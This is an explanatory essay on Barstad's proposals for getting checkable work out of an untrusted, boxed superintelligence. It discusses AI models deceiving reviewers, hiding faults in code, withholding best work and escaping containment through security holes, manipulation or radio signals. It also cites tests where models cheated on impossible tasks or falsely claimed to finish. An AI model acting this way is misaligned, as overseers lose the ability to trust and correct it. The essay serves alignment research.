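# Tor Økland Barstad's series on using an unaligned AGI to build an aligned one

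## What the series proposes and why checking matters

*AGI-assisted Alignment* is a series of posts that Tor Økland Barstad began in June 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and on its more technical sister site, the Alignment Forum. The series is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general abilities at or above human level, though Barstad mostly has in mind a superintelligence, which would be far above that level. An aligned system pursues what its operators intend, while an unaligned one may only appear to. Barstad asks whether people could use a superintelligence they do not trust to obtain one they can trust, and his answer is "maybe".

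The series makes proposals for future systems and reports no experiments. Barstad was a hobbyist who had followed superintelligence since 2009 and AI alignment since 2014. In the opening post, *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*, Barstad (2022) says he finds it hard to tell whether his ideas are new and helpful or old and misguided.

### The posts and what they are for

The opening post, published on 21 June 2022, sets out the problem and the general strategy. "Making it harder for an AGI to 'trick' us, with STVs" followed on 9 July. In it, Barstad suggests asking the AGI for narrow programs that people can check, which he calls STVs, rather than for answers. The third post, "Alignment with argument-networks and assessment-predictions", came out on 13 December. It proposes that an AI split its arguments into small steps and that software predict how human reviewers would judge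 each step. In 2023 Barstad continued in comment threads and shared drafts, mostly trying to state the same ideas more briefly and to explain how searching for contradictions could expose a bad way of scoring arguments.

Barstad never published a post on computational proofs. He first announced one as part three, then corrected himself and said that a future post might cover the subject. The index page, also titled *AGI-assisted Alignment*, lists only three posts, although it still calls the series ongoing.

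Barstad gives two reasons for the exercise. The first is that the first superintelligence might arrive before anyone has solved alignment, and the people controlling it would be better off with a plan than improvising. The second is that even if they believe they have solved alignment, they could be wrong, so another, independent way of checking the system would be very useful.

Barstad writes most of this as a dialogue with an "imaginary friend" who is rude about half-baked ideas. The friend suspects him of looking for a way around the alignment problem. Barstad responds by comparing his position to climate policy, where he supports both cutting carbon emissions now and researching geoengineering. He thinks the best outcome by far is for the first superintelligence to be aligned from the start, and he does not want the series to distract from that goal.

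Two assumptions shape the series. The first is that AI will go from clumsy to overwhelmingly capable in a short time. Here Barstad feels closer to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about AI catastrophe, than to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects AI systems to speed up alignment research substantially before they become catastrophically dangerous. Barstad would be glad if that happened, but he prefers to think about the case where it doesn't.

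The second assumption is that the operators have "boxed" the AGI by running it on isolated computers with restricted ways of affecting people and the outside world. The imaginary friend objects that the AGI might find a security hole before anyone asks it a question, hide its abilities so well that nobody thinks to box it, manipulate its operators, or use the computer's circuits to send radio signals. Barstad agrees with all of this but asks the friend to suppose, for the sake of discussion, that the containment works. In an abandoned later draft, *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?*, he lists successful containment among the prerequisites and adds that the operators must have erred on the side of containing the AGI too early. He says there that his techniques seem to have good odds of solving alignment in theory, but not necessarily in practice, because time and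 computing power will be short and keeping an AGI contained is a social and organisational problem as well as a technical one.

### The loop

Why not simply ask the boxed AGI for the source code of an aligned AGI, written so that people can verify it as easily as possible? Because a superintelligence that understands its operators well enough to please them could produce something that looks excellent either way. The operators would have no easy way of telling the honest answer from the fake. So Barstad starts lower and builds up:

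1. The operators ask for something that is hard to fake, typically a narrow program whose code they can read and whose output they can test.
2. They check it, and compare it with versions of the same program that other AI systems, and if possible people, have written.
3. If it passes, they have a new capability they trust, although they still do not trust the AGI that supplied it. They use it to check things that were previously beyond them, or to make their dealings with the AGI safer.
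4. They make a more ambitious request and go round again, hoping eventually to be able to check an aligned AGI.

Barstad would rather have the operators ask the AGI for a program that produces physics simulations than ask it directly how, for example, some machine will behave. People can inspect such a program more easily than they can inspect a superintelligence, and they can run it on cases where they already know the result. They might also put the direct question to a separate copy of the AGI and see whether its answer agrees with the program's. Neither copy should know what the other has been asked, since an AGI that can guess the purpose of a request has a better chance of tailoring a deception to it.

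Throughout, the operators limit how much the AGI can express. Barstad imagines a scale of danger that runs from an AGI answering yes or no to multiplication questions to one with internet access. Help with finding bugs falls in between, and the operators can make it safer by letting the AGI highlight suspicious lines of code, or supply inputs that trigger bad behaviour, but not write explanations. The imaginary friend points out that an example input can itself be text, and that directing someone's attention is a way to influence them, as in stage magic. Barstad concedes both points. His partial remedy is to record every change that people make on an AI's advice, and what the system would have produced without it.

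Mistakes can carry forward in a loop like this, because a flawed checking program that slips through in one round will approve flawed things in the next. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten rounds has an independent 5 per cent chance of letting something false through. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Barstad hopes for better, because each round should improve the tools for checking and some of those tools could re-examine earlier work. But he doesn't estimate the error in any single step. He says only that his outline might bring the total risk to "way less than 50%" if people follow it faithfully, and he gives no calculation for that figure. The friend makes a similar complaint, that having many techniques that each help a bit does not show that the process as a whole is safe.

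Several parts of the scheme predate 2022, and Barstad lists his predecessors. Eric Drexler had proposed building general capability out of narrower systems. Steve Omohundro's "Safe-AI Scaffolding" comes closest to the loop. Omohundro compares it to the wooden form on which builders lay a stone arch. People first build limited systems that are provably safe, then use them to build more powerful successors and prove things about those successors. Stuart Armstrong had written about "low-bandwidth oracles", AIs that answer questions through a very narrow channel. Barstad also cites Debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, and Christiano's work on amplification.

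Barstad differs most from Omohundro in his starting point. Omohundro starts with a system that is already safe, and each system in the chain passes that safety on to the next. Barstad's first system may be hostile, so the safety has to come from the checking.

### Is checking easier than producing?

The premise holds best for mathematical proofs. Finding a proof may take genius, but once it is written in a formal language, a simple program can confirm that every line follows from earlier lines by fixed rules, however untrustworthy its author. No such procedure settles whether a plan for building a safe superintelligence would work. If the plan comes with a persuasive essay, the reader can look for gaps and weigh the reasons, but the better the author is at persuasion, the less the reader's agreement counts as evidence for the plan.

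In his book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom had argued for exploiting this difference. He suggested asking a contained AI for answers that are difficult to find but easy to verify, such as mathematical proofs. He also suggested showing it a supposedly safe AI design and asking it to explain any serious flaw in twenty words or fewer. Barstad quotes a stronger claim from Christiano, that in practical research and development, verification is much easier than generation "in virtually every domain".

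Barstad opens the series with a line from Yudkowsky's essay "AGI Ruin" that weighs against relying on keeping an AI in a box. Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently powerful mind needs only a medium-bandwidth channel of influence to reach overpowering capabilities without human infrastructure. Christiano takes Yudkowsky to be claiming that people also could not verify an AI's contributions to alignment research, or any other proposal for a "pivotal act", a step large enough to change the world's prospects with AI. Barstad thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates what checking can do. He says that he cannot see why they disagree, and that this irks him.

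Part of the disagreement may come from the word "easier". It can mean that reviewing honest work takes less effort than doing it, which experience in research and development supports well. Barstad needs the stronger claim that *dishonest* work will fail the review even when its author is far cleverer than the reviewer. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) gives the example of an employer's code review, which may be good enough to catch innocent mistakes and still miss bugs that an employee is deliberately hiding. Similarly, a detective believes a suspect's detailed and consistent alibi partly because ordinary people can't invent stories that good, but a superintelligence could. So a check that works on human output can be much less reliable on an AGI's output.

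How much this matters depends on the kind of work. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. People judge some work by whether a number goes up. In ordinary science, experiments and mathematics can correct people's mistakes, and people have a fairly strong record of telling good work from bad. In what he calls conceptual research, reviewers can only think and argue, and their record is much weaker. Alignment includes all three kinds. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about automating the experimental part and using it to improve the evaluation of the rest, but he is discussing AIs at the level of top human researchers, and for most of the essay he supposes that they are not plotting against anyone. Barstad's case is harder because the AI may be more capable than that and may be plotting against people.

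In 2026 Anthropic researchers set AI agents to work on ten kinds of alignment failure. On deception, the agents' best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers, and it still worked on a model 4.5 times larger and in a separate multi-turn audit. This is some evidence for Christiano's expectation that useful help would come early, from systems well short of the one Barstad imagines. We can learn less from it about the checking problem, because people already had a way to score the agents' work.

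Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more worried in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, and their concern doesn't depend on the AI being hostile. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear standard of success, and they focus on fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge. Their central example is deciding what a set of experiments implies about a future system's alignment. They argue that training an AI to win human approval on such tasks removes only the errors people notice. They cite compelling but false mathematical proofs by existing systems, along with the developers' own tests on coding tasks. In those tests, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time when the task was impossible, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the work in 29 per cent of samples. Bowkis and colleagues add that many such errors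 are still fairly easy to catch. The false proofs count against Barstad's proposal only where a person checks them, since a formal checker would reject them.

Bowkis and colleagues also make a point that bears on the second step of the loop, where Barstad wants to compare results from several systems and treat agreement as reassuring. That works to the extent that the systems fail independently, but AIs that share weights, training data or methods are likely to share mistakes too. In Bowkis and colleagues' example, ten papers that each suggest a new AI is safe look like overwhelming evidence, even though all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption. Barstad does ask for different architectures and, where possible, human-written versions. But in his scenario the human versions would be the first to become unavailable, because the later requests are for things people can't write themselves.

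So the premise looks sound for proofs and for programs with a clear job, but doubtful for the question at the end of the loop, which is whether a given AGI is aligned. In much of the series, Barstad tries to extend the premise to that question by breaking fuzzy questions into pieces that people can judge. Bowkis and colleagues think this helps as long as each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but how far that holds for alignment research is, in their view, an open question.

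### Early objections

The most useful early criticism came from John Maxwell, who commented on the opening post. He said that he had some similar ideas himself and that Barstad should find a pessimist. He thought boxing was the biggest difficulty, but he also doubted that the operators could be sure their limits on communication were real. A person or a program has to check that the AGI's output stays within the permitted format. The AGI could show a person something harmful to read, or code that appears to do one thing and does another, and it could exploit a flaw in a program. Such restrictions therefore make disaster less likely but do not rule it out. Maxwell thought they could be good if people stacked many of them in the right way, and Barstad agreed entirely.

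Maxwell's other objection, which is harder to answer, concerns specifications. A machine-checked proof establishes that a program meets its specification, the formal statement of what the program should do, so a flawless proof of the wrong property would pass every mechanical test. Finding the right specification is one of the main difficulties in formal methods, and Maxwell thought it would be harder to hand over to an unfriendly AI than the proving. Barstad's reply did not address this directly, but he said that some of Maxwell's points touched on material he had cut for length or was saving for later parts.

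A second reader asked whether, given how far people might be from solving alignment, anything the AGI produced would look helpful, or whether the only output that looked helpful would be completely wrong. Barstad answered that training would keep adjusting a system until its output at least seemed good, though he allowed that an AGI might pretend to be less capable than it is. He called the possibility of output that looks helpful but is wrong one of the main problems the series was meant to address.

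Elsewhere on LessWrong, a commenter rejected the idea, arguing that a superintelligence would have to be aligned already to want to help with alignment, and that otherwise people would simply be building its successor. Barstad replied by imagining an AGI that cares only about its reward signal. Its first choice might be to seize control of the world. If it can't, its next choice is to produce output that its operators will reward, doing the job properly only where trickery won't work. On this view, the AGI can do good work without sharing its operators' goals, as long as that is its best remaining option.

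That answers the objection for the kind of AGI Barstad describes, which tries to score well on each request. It is a weaker answer for an AGI with longer-term plans, which might accept a poor score today, or withhold its best work, to protect a later opportunity. Carlsmith treats such withholding as a separate problem from sabotage, since being able to tell good research from bad does not make an AI hand over the good research. He calls trying to get safe, expert-level alignment work out of a scheming AI "quite scary", and thinks it would probably require strong methods for judging the output itself. When the commenter called the approach extremely dangerous and extremely unlikely to work, Barstad did not dispute the danger. He pointed instead to his second reason for the series, that the same methods could add a layer of security for people who believe their AGI is already aligned.

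## Asking for checkable programs instead of answers

Barstad begins "Making it harder for an AGI to 'trick' us, with STVs", the second post in the series, with a chess example. Suppose people want good chess moves and have only an AGI they don't trust. They could ask it for a move and an explanation, but if the AGI plays much better than they do, they have little hope of spotting a bad move with a convincing explanation. Barstad suggests they instead ask for a program that searches for good moves. They can then test whether it beats other chess programs, ideally while using less computation.

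Asking for the program also makes a targeted deception harder. An AGI that wants to mislead people about one particular position must build the deception into code that handles every position, and it may not know which position they care about. People may find a narrow program easier to understand than the reasons for a single move, and they can sometimes get a formal proof about its behaviour. Needlessly obscure code would be grounds for suspicion, because a superintelligence should be able to write clear code.

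The imaginary friend objects that a good chess program doesn't solve alignment, and that the real world is much messier than a board game. Barstad agrees, and says he chose a simplistic example to illustrate the principle. Chess is also an unusually favourable case, because the rules determine who wins and persuasion can't change the result.

### What makes a program an STV

STV stands for "Specialized Transparent Verifiable Program". Barstad calls the concept blurry, like "AI" and "AGI", and a program can be more or less specialized, transparent, and verifiable.

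A specialized program handles a narrow range of tasks, perhaps a single task with inputs from one field in one format. A program that plays only chess is more specialized than one that plays any board game, and both are far more specialized than an AGI. Some specialized programs need nothing that resembles reasoning. When a task does require reasoning, Barstad wants that reasoning to be limited to the task and isolated from the program's other parts, as far as possible.

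"Transparent" means that people can understand how the program works. Barstad asks only that this be no harder than necessary. The code should be split into separate modules that are hard to misread, and come with diagrams, plain descriptions and perhaps interactive tools for exploring it. Neural networks, which are hard to understand, may still be used as components if the rest of the design limits what they do and what they can affect.

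Programs vary most in how far they can be verified. At best, a formal proof shows that the whole program does what it should. Failing that, a proof might cover only some subroutines, or show that the output stays within some margin of the right answer. People can also test programs, for example by comparing a physics program's output with real measurements, or by giving a theorem-proving program theorems whose proofs they already have. Such tests are stronger if the AGI never had access to the data, since otherwise it could have stored the right answers in the program.

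In the comments, Barstad raises the harder question of whether anyone could prove that a module thinks about only one part of a subject, and he leaves it open. Showing that the module never considers the rest directly wouldn't be enough, because it might still take the rest into account indirectly.

### Programs that write programs

An STV can also produce other STVs. Barstad calls an STV that does this an "answer-generator-generator" and an ordinary one an "answer-generator". In the chess case, people might request a program that reads the rules of any board game and writes a player for it. They could try it on several other games before relying on its chess player. Barstad's own example is a much more ambitious program that builds a working model of an animal's brain from its DNA, without any direct information about brains. People could check whether the same machinery correctly predicts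 how the gut or a flower works.

The extra step leaves the AGI with less control over the final product, since it has to write a general program and can't adjust each answer itself. It also gives people another program to check, and a fault in the generator could affect everything it writes.

One commenter had been thinking about a similar setup, in which a powerful, opaque optimizer never acts on the world itself but writes agents in code that people can fully understand. They pointed to two simpler, nearer-term steps in that direction: DreamCoder, a system that learns to write programs, and deep symbolic regression, which looks for formulas that fit data.

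### Making misbehaviour hard to hide

The friend then raises the main difficulty, which is that an unfriendly AI could write STVs that pass every check and still misbehave. The fault might be so subtle that nobody could point to the lines responsible. Barstad says it is an open question how far people can guard against this, but he offers several ways to make it harder for an AI to do.

Barstad's loop includes a comparison between independent versions. He likens it to mathematics, where people may feel surer of a theorem that they can prove in different ways. Besides varying the design and the author, the operators could give one copy of an AGI a lot of background information and another very little. A false answer would then pass the comparison only if every version failed in the same way.

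The warning from Bowkis and colleagues about shared mistakes applies here, and deliberate deception makes the problem worse, because copies of one AGI might work out, without communicating, which false answer the others would choose. Disagreement is therefore more informative than agreement, since if two versions contradict each other, at least one is wrong.

Barstad also wants some STVs to try to rewrite different programs so that they share as many modules as possible, even if that made the programs slower. A module used in both a theorem prover and a physics program has to work in both. Ideally, its input wouldn't reveal which program was using it, so it couldn't be built to make mistakes only in the one that people check less well. He later compares this to building a car that fails only in certain rare conditions, which is harder if its parts also go into other vehicles that people test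 thoroughly. Sharing modules gives less protection against faults in how they fit together.

A proof that two programs behave alike could let people read a slow, clear version while running a fast, obscure one. The proof can chain together many small steps, like replacing `a+b` with `b+a` when both are numbers, to show that a rewritten program always gives the same output as the original. No general method can decide whether any two programs are equivalent, but the operators don't need one because the AGI has to supply the proof. If people ever found an input on which the two versions differed, they would have to question the whole proof system and whoever made it, as well as that one proof.

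Barstad suggests using these proofs to build others. A proof might show that one function matches another except on a certain range of inputs, and show exactly what the first function does on that range. Maxwell's point about specifications still applies, because if the clear version does the wrong thing, the fast version will too.

In the last of these defences, one STV turns a description into code, a second describes that code, a third writes new code from the new description, and so on. If the code's behaviour changes along the way, either one of the conversions went wrong or the original description was too vague. Barstad also proposes having programs search for two pieces of code that behave differently but produce the same description, which would show people what the description had left out. Stable behaviour is weaker evidence that the code is right, since a clear description of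 the wrong program can also pass through every conversion unchanged.

### Simulating machines before anyone builds them

The scheme has to deal with the physical world as well as software to be of much use. In a comment under the post, headed *Some comments regarding first uses of AGI outside of the digital realm*, Barstad discusses technologies such as molecular nanotechnology, which would build things with atomic precision. He thinks it could give its owners a decisive advantage, and that following a superintelligence's instructions for building it could be quite risky.

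A conventional simulation starts from a specific physical model and works out particular ways events could unfold. Barstad wants a program that accepts an incomplete description and gives the range of outcomes compatible with it, without spending computation on irrelevant details. If the description allows conditions in which a machine would behave strangely, the program should either find that behaviour or state clearly what it can't rule out. Because the program would be general, people could test it on known cases from many kinds of physical system.

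Barstad supports the idea with passages from Drexler's *Radical Abundance*. Nobody can predict the details of turbulent water in a pipe, but the turbulence stays within bounds, and the tap still works. Engineers, unlike scientists studying nature, can also choose designs whose behaviour they can calculate. That seems right, and it suggests that the operators should ask for machines that are easy to predict as well as a program to predict them.

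A simulator's success on familiar systems is weak evidence that it will be right about a machine that depends on effects those systems don't show. If the simulator predicts ranges, it could avoid being wrong by making them very wide, so its score would also have to reward narrow ranges. Barstad wouldn't rely on the simulator alone. He would have people build the first nanomachines inside a sealed enclosure, measure the process closely, and perhaps have a mechanism ready to turn everything inside into plasma if anything contradicted expectations. The systems proposing the designs would not know about the enclosure. Barstad notes that he is not a physicist or a chemist.

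### When people can check only some of the outputs

Barstad's term "test-range" means the inputs on which people check a program's outputs when scoring it. For some tasks, the test-range can cover almost all inputs. People can easily check whether a number is prime, and they can judge chess programs by having them play each other. But they can't find out whether a plan for a molecular machine works without building the machine, which they may be afraid to do. In 2023 Barstad wrote that most of the requests that would be useful to people fall outside the test-range.

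A program could therefore give correct answers for the inputs people test and false ones for the rest. As a defence, Barstad proposes making AIs compete to write the shortest program that passes the tests. In his example, they write a function that calculates the area of a square from the length of its side. The competitors know that people will test only sides between 3.2 and 4.77, and one of them wants people to believe that a square with sides of 10 has an area of 43.

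In Python, the correct calculation is `s*s`, which is three characters long. The dishonest competitor needs the same multiplication to pass the tests, plus an exception for the lie, as in `43 if s==10 else s*s`, which is 20 characters long. Nobody tests a side of 10, so the false answer loses no points for accuracy, but the extra code loses points for length, and a competent rival who writes `s*s` will win.

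Short code is a proxy for general code, which applies the same rule to all its inputs. Barstad gives the example of a calculator, where special circuitry for 237 + 418 would look suspicious. He suggests other measures of generality, such as mapping which parts of a program one could remove without changing most of its outputs. A program that works out how to deceive people may also need more computation than one that only looks for the right answer.

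All this works for the square because the shortest rule that passes the tests is also the right one. An example that isn't Barstad's shows what happens when the shortest rule is wrong. The absolute value of a number is its size without the sign, so 3 and −3 both have an absolute value of 3. Suppose people can test a program for absolute values only on zero and positive numbers. The shortest program that passes is `x`, which returns its input unchanged and is five characters shorter than the correct program, `abs(x)`. Every competitor trying for the top score will submit `x`, and all of them will agree that the absolute value of −3 is −3. Their agreement is no evidence that the answer is right, even though none of them has hidden anything.

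One of Barstad's checks would favor the wrong program here. He thinks people will often have reason to trust a program less if it could be rewritten, without making it longer, to do just as well on the checkable inputs but behave differently on the others. The correct program fails this check, because shortening `abs(x)` to `x` changes only the results for negative numbers. The wrong program passes, because no other program that short gets the tested numbers right.

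Barstad knows that the principle doesn't always hold. He says the pressure for short code could even force a program to overfit, matching the tested cases at the expense of the rest. As a safeguard, he would run some rounds with a smaller test range than necessary and see whether the programs' predictions changed. For absolute values they wouldn't change, because `x` would still win if people tested only the numbers from 0 to 10.

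Barstad would also sometimes tell the AIs that the range was larger than it was, and award no points for those rounds. This could work better, since an AI that expected a test on negative numbers would write `abs(x)`, and people would see the disagreement. However, the AI has to believe what it is told about the range, and he accepts that AIs might guess which tests people are unlikely to carry out.

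The most promising of his remedies uses tasks where people can check every output. They would hold out some inputs, let the AIs compete on the rest, and then check whether the winners were right about the held-out inputs. By repeating this many times, people could learn when short code is a good guide. They might learn to distrust it when the correct rule could change somewhere beyond the tested inputs. But they would still have to decide whether a task they can't check resembles the ones where short code worked.

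### How much can a narrow program do?

The friend doubts that STVs can do enough. Many useful tasks may need something close to general intelligence, and an STV presumably becomes harder to verify the more it resembles an AGI. The friend also brings up expert systems, early AI programs that relied on explicit rules and mostly couldn't cope with the complexity of the real world.

Barstad says he has no watertight argument, but his gut feeling is "somewhat optimistic". A superintelligence could write far more elaborate and creative rule-based programs than people ever have, and he would find it suspicious if it did no better. He thinks people often call a problem hopeless when only crude methods fail on it. One of his examples is protein folding, which many people used to think was computationally intractable.

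That example only partly supports Barstad. AlphaFold, the DeepMind system behind the breakthrough, is specialized, and scientists can compare its predictions with measured structures. But it predicts protein shapes with a large neural network, which isn't the kind of readable program Barstad wants. His suspicion could also be misplaced. If a task has no readable solution, even an honest AGI will fail to produce one, and the operators may have no way to tell whether it was unable or unwilling.

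His other reply is that programs for very different jobs may have much in common. A chess program searches for strong moves, a theorem prover for proof steps and an inventor for ways of building things. If the same search procedure can work in several fields, people can test it where they can judge the results and then use it where they can't.

The friend points out that even a perfect search finds only whatever scores highest, so the scoring has to reflect what people actually want. Barstad accepts this, and says it will be harder for some STVs than for others. An imperfect measure of code readability would still help, and people could correct it when they noticed that it missed obvious improvements. He would give the harder scoring jobs to other STVs, including programs that predict how people would judge a piece of work.

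## Scoring arguments by predicted human judgement

Barstad's third post deals with questions that tests alone can't settle, such as whether a design for an AGI is safe. Answering them takes reasoning, which in Barstad's scenario comes from an AI that may want to mislead people. His proposal centres on programs that predict human judgement. The AI splits its argument into small linked steps, the programs predict how particular people would judge them, and a "score-function" combines the predictions into a rating of how far to trust the whole argument.

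### What goes into an argument-network

One of Barstad's examples comes from the proof that there is always a larger prime number. Testing can't settle this either, since there is no last case to test. The usual proof multiplies together every prime up to some point and adds 1. Dividing the result by any of those primes leaves a remainder of 1, so none of them is a factor. But every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so there must be a larger prime.

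An AI would turn this into an "argument-network" by giving each step its own node. Some nodes contain only an assumption, which a reviewer can accept or reject. Others contain a step of reasoning, with its assumptions, its conclusion and an explanation of why the conclusion follows. In one node, the assumption might be that P is the product of all the primes on the list, and the conclusion that dividing P + 1 by any of them leaves a remainder of 1. That conclusion would then be an assumption in another node, and the network would record the link. Someone reviewing a step of reasoning only has to judge whether its conclusion follows from its assumptions. They can do this without knowing what the whole argument is about, which is what Barstad would prefer.

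The operators could leave less room for persuasive wording by writing a short list of templates and rejecting any node that doesn't fit one. In Barstad's toy template, a thing belongs to one category, everything in that category belongs to a second, and so the thing belongs to the second. The AI can fill in "Socrates", "human" and "mortal", but it can't change the rest of the wording. Templates don't control an argument's content, though, so an AI could fill in the same one with "whales", "fish" and "animals that breathe through gills". The reasoning would be valid, but a reviewer would still have to notice the false premise that whales are fish.

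The programs would also predict how people would answer questions about a node's clarity, which Barstad calls "meta-questions". Most reviewers would find the statement "4 is a prime number" clear but disagree with it. They might agree with "the system respects people's wishes" but think it could mean several things. The score-function needs answers about both agreement and clarity, because an AI could get people to accept a vague statement in one sense and then use it in another. Other questions are about how the AI put the network together, for instance whether a node relies on an assumption that it doesn't list.

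The proof about primes is an easy case, because a formal proof checker could verify it without predicting anyone's opinion. Barstad also wants networks about code, machines and AI designs. He expects the AI to do much of this indirectly, by writing a program, arguing step by step that the program works, and relying on its output. To establish the Pythagorean theorem, the AI might build a theorem prover and argue that people can trust the prover, without explaining any proof of the theorem. Reviewers could also approve a set of inference rules once and let a computer apply them.

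Some steps would still involve ambiguous ideas. In *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?*, Barstad compares such steps to wood in a skyscraper, which is fine in places but not for the whole building. That seems sensible, but an argument that an AGI is aligned would need ambiguous steps to connect precise results about code to what people mean by "aligned". A mistake there could make the conclusion wrong even if the rest of the network were correct.

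One commenter objected to treating people's ability to evaluate arguments as a source of ground truth. Barstad asked what the alternative would be, since scientists need arguments to interpret their observations and someone has to argue that a formal proof is about the right thing. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to avoid human judgement altogether, but it doesn't show that human judgement is good enough for this job.

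### Why predict people instead of asking them?

Barstad wants real people to see as little as possible of what the AGI writes. Each node is a message from a superintelligence, and nobody knows how easily such a message could manipulate a person. Reviewing a whole argument might also take someone more than a lifetime, while a program could predict many different reviewers' answers for every node.

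The operators would therefore hide the contents of nodes by default. They would still need some real reviews to check whether the predictions were accurate. Barstad would start with nodes based on arguments that people wrote, and later move on to AI-written nodes that seem harmless, such as ones containing only mathematics. The reviewers would have no internet access and little contact with the operators, so that a reviewer manipulated by the AI could do little damage. Barstad adds that these restrictions would be needed only until robust alignment was in place.

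These precautions bring back the problem of the limited test-range. The operators would check the predictions mostly on steps written by people, then rely on them for steps written by a superintelligence. The AI would also seek a high score by looking for nodes that the prediction program rates highly, including those the program rates highly by mistake. A program that is right about nearly all ordinary arguments could be wrong about the ones the AI picks.

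As with STVs, Barstad would compare several programs and trust their outputs only when they agree, though this wouldn't catch mistakes that all the programs make. The programs could also return no answer when their confidence is low.

### Turning predictions into a score

Barstad says the score-function should take into account whether people would agree with each node, how confident they would be, and how certain the program's prediction is. It could mark a node down for sloppy reasoning, for demanding too much of people's short-term memory, or for resembling arguments that often mislead them. A strict score-function could give zero to any network that breaks a rule. Barstad doesn't give an algorithm for calculating the score.

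The score-function could give more weight to reviewers who are hard to fool. To identify them, the prediction programs could estimate how easy it would be to convince each person of contradictory claims. Answering "I don't know" to everything wouldn't be enough to qualify. *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?* adds that the programs could predict how people would answer in conditions that encourage careful thought. Reviewers might assess one step at a time, with a minimum thinking time and a reminder of common mistakes, and Barstad would also make sure they had high blood sugar.

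Even a little disagreement could be informative. Barstad imagines a node that most people would accept, but that 1 per cent of those who are hard to fool would disagree with. If, for most nodes, fewer than 0.1 per cent of that group disagree, the increase might mean that something is wrong, and a majority vote would miss it.

Checking predictions this fine would take a lot of people. If 100 hard-to-fool people reviewed the suspicious node, there would be about a 37 per cent chance that none of them disagreed. If they reviewed an ordinary node with a disagreement rate of 0.1 per cent, there would be about a 10 per cent chance that at least one of them disagreed. The operators would need several hundred such reviewers to tell the two rates apart reliably, and some people would disagree only because they were tired or had misread the question. Barstad acknowledges that the predicted answers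 of a group's members may be hard to test if the group is too small.

The score also depends on how the nodes fit together. Barstad would be wary of long chains of reasoning, and of networks that collapse, like an unstable building, if someone removes a few pillars. He suggests this rough procedure:

1. Give each node a probability of being wrong, based on its own score.
2. Estimate which nodes are likely to be wrong together, for example because they contain nearly the same step.
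3. Simulate many cases in which different nodes turn out to be wrong, and count how often the remaining ones still support the conclusion.

An example that isn't Barstad's shows how much an argument's structure affects its reliability. If an argument needs 1,000 steps, and each independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that they are all correct is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If the AI finds a second, independent argument of the same kind for the same conclusion, the chance that at least one is sound rises to 1 − (1 − 0.37)², or about 60 per cent. For a single 1,000-step argument to be 99 per cent reliable, each step could have only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong.

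People tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors aren't independent. If both routes rely on a kind of reasoning that people misjudge, they may fail together, and the second route adds little. Within a single route, shared errors can make the chain more reliable than independent errors would. If all 1,000 steps apply one rule, and there is a 99.9 per cent chance that the rule is right, the whole chain could be 99.9 per cent reliable too. The result therefore depends heavily on the second step of Barstad's procedure, for which he mentions only "various methods and heuristics". If an AI deliberately chooses steps that people misjudge, an error rate measured on ordinary arguments wouldn't apply to those steps.

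People can also miss a flaw because they see only one node at a time. A concept might seem fine in two nodes but mean something slightly different in each. In *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?*, Barstad suggests having adversarial AIs look for such cases and write questions that refer to several nodes at once. That would help, but the reviewers' task would be less simple than judging each node separately.

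### How a program might predict a person

In the second post, Barstad considers several ways to build these prediction programs. One is brain emulation, which means simulating a person's brain in enough detail to get the answers the person would give. Another is a partial model, which predicts the answers and some aspects of brain activity without simulating everything. The AGI could also supply explicit rules for how people tend to respond in a narrow range of situations, perhaps with neural networks used for a few limited tasks.

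To argue that the simpler methods could sometimes work, Barstad imagines a smart, cooperative person answering easy multiplication questions. A calculator would predict most of their answers. But this works because the person gets the answers right, and the score-function must also predict when people will get things wrong.

Barstad wants the programs to predict people's answers and, where possible, other data such as eye movements, pauses between keystrokes or brain scans, because people could then catch more of the programs' mistakes. He suggests planning the experiments in advance, since the data might be needed at short notice.

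A brain emulation could be conscious and suffer, and Barstad warns that this could happen on an enormous scale. He recommends avoiding simulations that might be conscious and, in case people misjudge which ones are, also avoiding simulations of processes that would be likely to suffer if they were conscious. These rules may exclude the most faithful emulations, since there is no agreed test for consciousness. Scoring a network could also mean running an emulation repeatedly, and testing how easily the emulated person is fooled would involve showing them deceptive arguments.

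Later on, Barstad would like to predict the judgements of idealised people, with better short-term memories and fewer biases. That could avoid some human mistakes, but no such people exist to check the predictions against.

Research since 2022 suggests that programs can predict people fairly well in some settings. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model they had fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing psychological models did, and it also did well on some new kinds of task. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built simulations of 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. The simulations predicted the people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two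 weeks later.

Critics doubt that Centaur works the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, while people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the task instructions or replaced them with misleading ones, and Centaur often still predicted the original choices well. This suggests that it relied partly on patterns in the data rather than on understanding the task.

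Barstad doesn't need a prediction program to think like a person, as long as its predictions are right. But the criticism still matters for his proposal, because a program that relies on such patterns may fail when an AI writes something unlike the program's training data. Neither study asked people to judge steps in an adversary's argument. And if people don't always give the same answer twice, disagreement will be hard to predict to within a fraction of a per cent.

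### Bayes-games

Barstad's main suggestion for getting good predictions is a contest he calls a "Bayes-game". Two AIs bet on the results of experiments, such as how a particular person will answer a question about a node, and one AI's gain is the other's loss. A confident bet earns more if it is right but loses much more if it is wrong. Each AI can bet against predictions it thinks are mistaken. Barstad hopes this will help people find rare bad predictions, because the opponent has a reason to look for them.

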